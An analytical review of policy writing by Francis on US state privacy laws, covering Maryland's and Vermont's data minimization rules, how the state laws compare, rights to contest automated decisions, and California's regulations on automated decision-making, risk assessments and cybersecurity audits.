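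Suppose an online shop wants to train a model on its customers' past orders. Under Maryland's test for ordinary data, the shop has to show that it needed the order records to run the shop. If it did and it disclosed training as a purpose, it may use them to train the model, but it may not gather extra data just for training. A limit on processing would be much harder to satisfy, since the shop would have to show that the training itself was necessary for something the customers had requested. Maryland applies that stricter kind of limit to sensitive data, so the shop would be wise to keep health-related purchases out of the training set.

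Francis also asks whether developers need personal data at all. In some cases they could use publicly available information, deidentified data (which no longer identifies a particular person) or synthetic data (which is artificially generated), all of which may fall outside privacy law. Developers could use these alternatives to avoid the rule, but the better the alternatives work, the harder it is to argue that personal data is necessary.

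Industry's fears are broader. The white paper cites an article by Paul Lekas and Anton van Seventer, who called a similar rule in a 2024 federal bill a "hidden AI ban". They argued that permitting only predetermined uses of data would hold back American technology. "Ban" is too strong a word for Maryland's rule, because companies may still train on ordinary data they have validly collected.

A substantive rule might even help with some AI work. Testing a system for bias often requires demographic data, and procedural laws require opt-in consent to use the sensitive kinds. Francis suggests that companies burdened by this requirement might welcome a rule that does not depend on consent. But they would benefit only if bias testing counted as necessary, which is far from certain under Maryland's "strictly necessary" standard.

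### The arguments of privacy advocates and industry

Francis reports that EPIC objects to procedural rules, arguing that the words "as disclosed to the consumer" let businesses collect whatever they list in policies nobody reads. Advocates want companies, rather than the people whose data they use, to bear the burden of protecting privacy.

Francis answers that this view "arguably gives short shrift" to the protection that procedural rules provide. A company has to identify its purposes in advance and ask for consent to go beyond them, and it always needs consent for sensitive data. People also differ on which uses of their data are harmful. The reply is fairly convincing for sensitive data, if regulators police manipulative consent prompts. It is weaker for ordinary data, because a company can easily list more purposes. In Vermont, Francis reported the criticism that procedural rules have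 no "substantive backstop" against companies that disclose too broadly, and mentioned "natural checks and balances" without saying what they were.

Industry complains that Maryland-style rules are subjective because a regulator could decide at any time that a company had not needed the data. Francis replies that regulators already make such judgments under procedural rules, which also require data to be "reasonably necessary" for a purpose. The risk may therefore differ only in degree. That is right, but the difference could be large because a company in a procedural state can write the purpose itself.

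Critics also argue that a vague rule could lead to more data collection, because companies would declare their advertising "necessary". Francis doubts this, because a procedural rule only requires companies to disclose the advertising. Sensitive data may be an exception, since a procedural rule would require consent, while the vague rule lets a company proceed without it if the company persuades itself that the data is strictly necessary.

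Francis largely agrees with industry that the rules are uncertain. It is unclear whether fraud prevention, content moderation or checking customers' identity with biometrics counts as necessary to provide a service. Maryland's law also lacks the exception for public-interest research that most states have, which could obstruct studies that use sensitive data. Francis concludes that a workable rule has to allow socially beneficial uses of data and low-risk uses that businesses routinely depend on.

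### Options for a better rule

The white paper ends with a drafting exercise. It starts from a rule like Maryland's and considers four ways to make it more flexible:

- **Read it generously.** This is the simplest option, but companies would stretch the rule until a regulator stopped them. Adding factors like California's would give them more guidance.
- **List permitted purposes.** The 2022 federal bill had seventeen. Lists go out of date, so Francis suggests a catch-all for similar activities or letting a regulator add new ones.
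- **Add a balancing test.** The law could weigh benefits against harms, as the FTC's unfairness test does. That is flexible but uncertain, although past FTC cases would help to define it.
- **Allow anything else with consent.** Washington does this for health data. Asking for consent makes little sense for fraud prevention, so this option works best in combination with another.

Francis recommends none of the four. The data loyalty proposal had relied on an exception for legitimate interests, which closely resembles the balancing test. The white paper now warns that privacy advocates may see such a test as an exception so broad that it defeats the rule. New York's children's law lists nine permitted purposes and requires consent for everything else. This combination looks the most practical because it gives a clear answer for routine activities and still allows unusual ones.

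### Whether the analysis is neutral

Francis told the Vermont committees that the labels "procedural" and "substantive" are "not meant to be a value judgement" on how protective the rules are. The white paper has a footnote to the same effect. The labels describe the rules accurately. Someone who wants to be asked before a company uses their health data might reasonably prefer the procedural rule, since Maryland's law requires no consent where the use is strictly necessary.

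The analysis around the labels is less balanced than the labels themselves. The white paper gives much more space to the difficulties of Maryland's rule than to those of the procedural one, calls the new standards "nebulous" and predicts confusion. Much of this is natural for a new rule that nobody has enforced. But the white paper also defends procedural rules against the advocates, including in its "short shrift" remark. That defense does not appear in the 2024 article, and it makes the later version lean toward the existing majority rule.

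Another revision is harder to interpret because it softens both industry's objection and Francis's reply. In 2024 Francis wrote that a rule like Maryland's "certainly increases" the chance that an enforcer will find a use of data impermissible, and that this "is" a difference of degree. In the 2025 white paper, the rule "could" increase the risk of subjective enforcement, and the difference "may be" one of degree. Overall, the white paper is mildly cautious about Maryland's approach but rejects some of the stronger claims against it.

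### Maryland's rule in practice

Maryland's law took effect on October 1, 2025, but does not apply to data processing before April 1, 2026, according to the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024) from CCIA, a technology trade group. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each, and repeat violations up to $25,000.

The Maryland Office of the Attorney General has offered one piece of guidance on necessity. Its FAQ page, *Data Privacy in Maryland*, tells businesses to judge what is reasonably necessary by "the expectations of the reasonable consumer" about how a business will use the data. Francis did not consider this a significant clarification but thought it might mean that Maryland was converging with California. If so, the three kinds of rule may in practice become two, at least for ordinary data. The guidance does not explain "strictly necessary".

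Enforcement may not clarify much soon, because the Maryland Office of the Attorney General has few people to do it. The legislature provided none of the four additional staff the office had requested as the minimum for meaningful enforcement, according to the office's *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025). The office had one attorney with the necessary expertise, available only part of the time, and no technologists, while Connecticut's privacy unit had six attorneys and a technical expert. Maryland's office therefore planned "limited to no proactive sweeps or investigations" and expected to concentrate on high-impact cases.

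In February 2026, Francis told the Vermont committees that nobody had yet enforced the Maryland, Washington or New York rules. That August, twelve privacy and civil rights groups, including EPIC, asked Maryland's attorney general to act against data brokers and other companies. Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* that the groups accused the companies of selling residents' location data to law enforcement, selling personal information to immigration authorities, or both. Penlink and Thomson Reuters denied breaking the law, and the attorney general's office declined to comment. The case would test how the law applies to companies without direct customers, whose position Francis had found very uncertain. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 partly clarified this by explicitly limiting what data brokers may sell.

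Congress could still override the rule. The proposed SECURE Data Act would replace Maryland's protections, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections* (2026).

### Vermont's choice

Vermont came close to adopting Maryland's approach in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill with a similar rule, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it. EPIC had praised the bill's "meaningful limits" on data collection in *Vermont Passes Landmark Data Privacy Bill* (2024). The state's business lobby welcomed the veto and wanted a law that "aligns with neighboring states," according to the Vermont Chamber's *Senators Listen to Vermont Businesses, Uphold Veto on Data Privacy*. As late as April 2026, EPIC (2026) was supporting a draft of a new bill, S.71, with strong minimization provisions.

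The version Scott signed on June 16, 2026, has a procedural rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026), which names no author, describes its wording as slightly unusual. Companies may collect what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes they have disclosed. Maryland's law uses the same phrase but ties it to a product the consumer requested. Francis's classification helps here because the shared phrase makes the two laws look more alike than they are. Connecticut adopted the same wording as Vermont in 2025.

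Vermont requires both consent and reasonable necessity for sensitive data. A company's privacy notice must also state whether it gathers people's data for training large language models, or uses or sells the data for that purpose, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Vermont enacts comprehensive privacy law*. This disclosure requirement does not restrict the training.

EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to reject the final bill, hoping for stronger protections, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2028. It will let a free news site keep tracking its adult readers for advertising, as long as the site discloses the tracking and lets them opt out.

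## Comparing state privacy laws and their rules on automated decisions

Besides his work on data minimization, Francis has compared state privacy laws as a whole in two reports that he wrote alone. *Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2024) is an accessible introduction to the nineteen state laws. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) updated it thirteen months later. Both reports also cover automated decisions, which California regulated in much more detail in 2025.

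### Two models for nineteen laws

The reports divide a privacy law into five components: the organizations it covers, the data it covers, the rights it gives people, the duties it puts on businesses, and enforcement. For each component, Francis describes the typical wording and then notes which states depart from it. This works well because most of the laws are based on a common model.

Eighteen of the nineteen state privacy laws use the framework of the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State's legislators first considered in 2019. It never passed, largely because legislators could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue. Virginia enacted the first law on this model in 2021, and Colorado and Connecticut followed with stronger versions. The eighteen laws cover about 108 million people. The exception, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, covers about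 39 million.

| Subject | California | Washington Privacy Act framework |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' data | Covered | Usually excluded |
| Sensitive data | People can tell a business to limit its use | A business needs opt-in consent |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and a separate privacy agency | Attorney general only |
| Regulations | Extensive | Broad power to write them in only a few states |
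| Lawsuits by individuals | Only over data breaches | None |

Under both models, people can see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. A company can therefore use much of the same compliance system in every state, and Francis calls the laws "partially-interoperable". The exemptions are less uniform. Twelve of the nineteen laws broadly exempt nonprofits, and fourteen exempt any financial institution subject to a federal financial privacy law. One worry is that a car dealership with a financing arm could claim the financial exemption for its whole business.

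Most states on the Washington model originally covered companies that handled the data of at least 100,000 residents. Montana set its threshold at 50,000 in 2023, and Delaware chose 35,000. Francis recalculated the thresholds as shares of each state's population to check whether these were really lower. Montana's 50,000 was more than 4% of its residents, while 100,000 is only about 1% of Virginia's. By this measure, Montana's threshold was the highest until the state halved it in 2025.

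### What changed between the editions

The second edition covers the same nineteen laws because no state passed a new one in 2025. The population under the Washington framework rose from 106 million to 108 million only because Francis used newer estimates.

The second edition's main additions are a section on location data and a review of the nine states that amended their laws in 2025. Connecticut, for example, banned targeted advertising to people under 18, and Oregon banned the sale of precise location data. Francis and David Stauss had already reviewed the year's changes in a November 2025 retrospective for the IAPP. The second edition also adds a warning that the common framework "is becoming increasingly fragmented", although it still calls the laws partly interoperable.

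No state passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2025, after seven had done so in each of the two previous years. Francis doubted that legislators had lost interest, and suggested that the states most likely to act might already have done so. More states passed laws in 2026, which counts against that suggestion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, 23 states had comprehensive privacy laws by September 2026. Francis left Florida out of his count because most of its law applies only to certain companies with revenue above $1 billion. If FPF still leaves it out, four states passed laws in 2026, including Vermont.

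### The right to contest an automated decision

State privacy laws regulated some uses of AI through rules on profiling before most legislators were writing AI bills. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's finances, health or behavior. Laws based on the Washington model typically let people opt out of profiling that contributes to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", such as those about loans, housing, insurance or jobs. The phrase comes from the GDPR.

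An opt-out helps only people who know about the profiling before the decision. Some states also limit it to "solely automated" decisions. Francis points out that people can disagree about how much human involvement a "solely automated" decision can have, which may affect whether companies put a person in the process. Connecticut dealt with this by extending its opt-out to "any automated decision" from July 2026.

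In May 2024 Minnesota became the first state to add a right to contest the result of an automated decision. Suppose a large property company's software rejects a rental application because it recorded the applicant's income incorrectly. The applicant can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data. If feasible, the company must also explain what the applicant could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future. If the applicant shows that the income figure was wrong, the company must correct it and reevaluate the application.

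Connecticut adopted a narrower version in June 2025. It does not require the company to explain what would have changed the outcome. It guarantees correction and reevaluation only for housing decisions, so someone refused a loan because of an error would not be guaranteed either.

The state laws list job opportunities among the decisions they cover, but outside California they exclude employees' data. Francis therefore considers it unclear how far the rights to opt out and contest apply at work.

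### California's rules for automated decisions

California's privacy agency finalized regulations in September 2025 on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) explains what the regulations require of businesses. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using ADMT have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the ADMT rules.

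Those rules apply when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. They do not cover advertising. A decision with human involvement falls outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves every recommendation without analyzing it would not meet this test.

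Earlier drafts were much broader, covering software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision and decisions about "access to" a service, which could have included a navigation app directing someone to a hospital. FPF asked the agency to clarify "substantially facilitates", according to *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*, and the agency replaced the phrase. Francis and Gluck note that California's separate civil rights regulations on employment still apply when software merely influences a human decision, so an employer could fall outside the privacy rules and still have to follow the civil rights regulations.

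A business that uses ADMT for one of these decisions has three main duties to the people affected:

- **Notice.** By the time it collects data for this use, it must explain the specific purpose, how the system reaches a decision and what happens to people who opt out.
- **Opt-out.** It must offer at least two ways to opt out, and stop using the system on a person's data within 15 business days of a request. A cookie banner is not enough.
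- **Access.** On request, it must explain the logic of the system and how it used the output to decide that person's case.

A business that buys its software may struggle to give these explanations because it may not know how the product works. Francis and Gluck expect businesses to sign contracts that require vendors to provide the information they need.

The exceptions to the opt-out are broad. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Employers and schools are also exempt when they use ADMT solely to assess whether an applicant can do the work, as long as the system does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception applies to assigning work and setting pay. In one passage, Francis and Gluck suggest that employers need a human appeal process as well, but their list presents these as separate exceptions. If the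 list is right, a rejected job applicant may be entitled to an explanation without being able to opt out or appeal.

### Risk assessments and cybersecurity audits

California also requires a business to conduct a risk assessment before certain activities, including selling personal data, processing sensitive data and using ADMT for a significant decision. The requirement also covers using personal data to train a system for such decisions, which is new among state privacy laws. "Training" includes later fine-tuning, so a business may have to reassess a system it has used for years.

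The assessment must weigh the benefits of the activity against the risks to people's privacy. It must also identify the minimum personal data needed for the purpose, which Francis and Gluck call a "hidden data minimization assessment". Businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete assessments for activities that began before the regulations took effect.

The attorney general or the privacy agency can require a business to hand over the resulting report within 30 days. But the report does not have to include the benefits or harms the business identified, so a regulator may see the conclusion without the considerations behind it. An earlier draft would have required businesses to submit summaries of their assessments regularly. Under the final version, they routinely submit little more than the number of assessments, the kinds of data involved and a statement that this information is true.

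California is the first state to require cybersecurity audits under a comprehensive privacy law. Businesses whose data processing poses a significant security risk need one every year, and the earliest reports are due in April 2028. The auditor can be an employee but must be independent of the security program, and cannot rely mainly on management's assurances. The regulations list eighteen components to consider, such as encryption and access controls. An existing audit under an industry standard counts only if it meets all the requirements, on its own or with additions.

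### The dispute over the common model

In a 2025 report, EPIC and the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the same nineteen laws, giving nine states an F and none an A. California scored highest, with 69 points out of 100, while Virginia got 11. Some scores are inconsistent; Maryland has 52 points in the summary and 51 in its own entry. The report gave the most weight to data minimization, enforcement and individuals' right to sue, so laws based on the Washington model were bound to score badly.

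EPIC and PIRG attribute the laws' similarity to lobbying. They report that an Amazon lobbyist gave Virginia's bill to its sponsor. Senator Sara Love of Maryland testified that an industry coalition had marked up her bill to match Virginia's, Delaware's or another similar law. In Montana, a lobbyist told Senator Daniel Zolnikov that Connecticut's model was too difficult for companies to comply with, but Zolnikov later heard the same lobbyist say in Maryland that industry would be happy with it. The lobbyist's two statements are hard to reconcile with the argument that companies only wanted consistent rules.

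Francis mentions the lobbying only in a footnote, as "another possible contributing factor". His main explanation is that California's law was too unstable to copy. It began as a ballot initiative, the legislature passed a similar bill in a hurry, and voters and regulators then kept changing it. The two explanations are compatible, since an unstable law is easier to lobby against, but the evidence from legislators deserved more than a footnote. Francis also says the Washington bill grew stronger over the years, while EPIC and PIRG say lobbyists worked to weaken it, though both could be true of different drafts.

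There are smaller disagreements about what the laws say:

| Law | EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund | Francis |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | People can learn which specific third parties received data | They can learn only the categories of third parties |
| Delaware | Bans targeted advertising to minors | Probably allows it with a teenager's consent |
| Nebraska | Does not require companies to honor browser opt-out signals | Requires it |

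Francis appears to be right about Maryland, where he quotes the statute, and about Delaware, where he cites the attorney general's guidance. None of these points changes EPIC and PIRG's conclusion that the laws are weak overall.

EPIC and PIRG disagree with Francis more deeply about values. They consider the right to sue the most important privacy protection a legislature can give people, and describe "interoperability" as a pretext for opposing stronger rules. Francis treats interoperability as a practical feature of the laws and takes no position on whether individuals should be able to sue. A common framework can still be strong. EPIC's own model bill, written with Consumer Reports, starts from Connecticut's law and adds stricter protections.

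### Delaware's amendments and the 2026 posts

Delaware's governor signed amendments to the state's privacy law on September 2, 2026. They take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Delaware enacts HB 380*, by Hahn and Harris, who work for the advertising industry's trade association. The Future of Privacy Forum lists its post on the amendments among Francis's posts.

Delaware Public Media (2026) reported that the new law lowers the size thresholds again and expands the definition of sensitive data to include inferences about matters such as race, sexual orientation and health. A retailer that guesses from a customer's purchases that they are depressed would therefore need consent to use that guess.

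Delaware also added contract requirements and rights related to "reports" that companies disclose to others for profiling decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that these provisions refer to "residents" rather than "consumers". State privacy laws usually define "consumer" to exclude people acting as employees, so the broader word may close part of the employment gap that Francis identified in 2025.

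"It's Just Math", another post on Francis's FPF page, covers the debate over what counts as biometric data. Many states protect only data that a company uses to identify someone, but several now include data that it could use that way. Only the broader definition covers a stored faceprint that nobody has yet matched to a person. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund favor that definition because a faceprint is sensitive whether or not it has been matched.

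The page also lists FPF's comments on the rules for children's online services under Vermont's 2025 Age-Appropriate Design Code. FPF submitted the comments as an organization, so they are weaker evidence of Francis's own views than the two reports.
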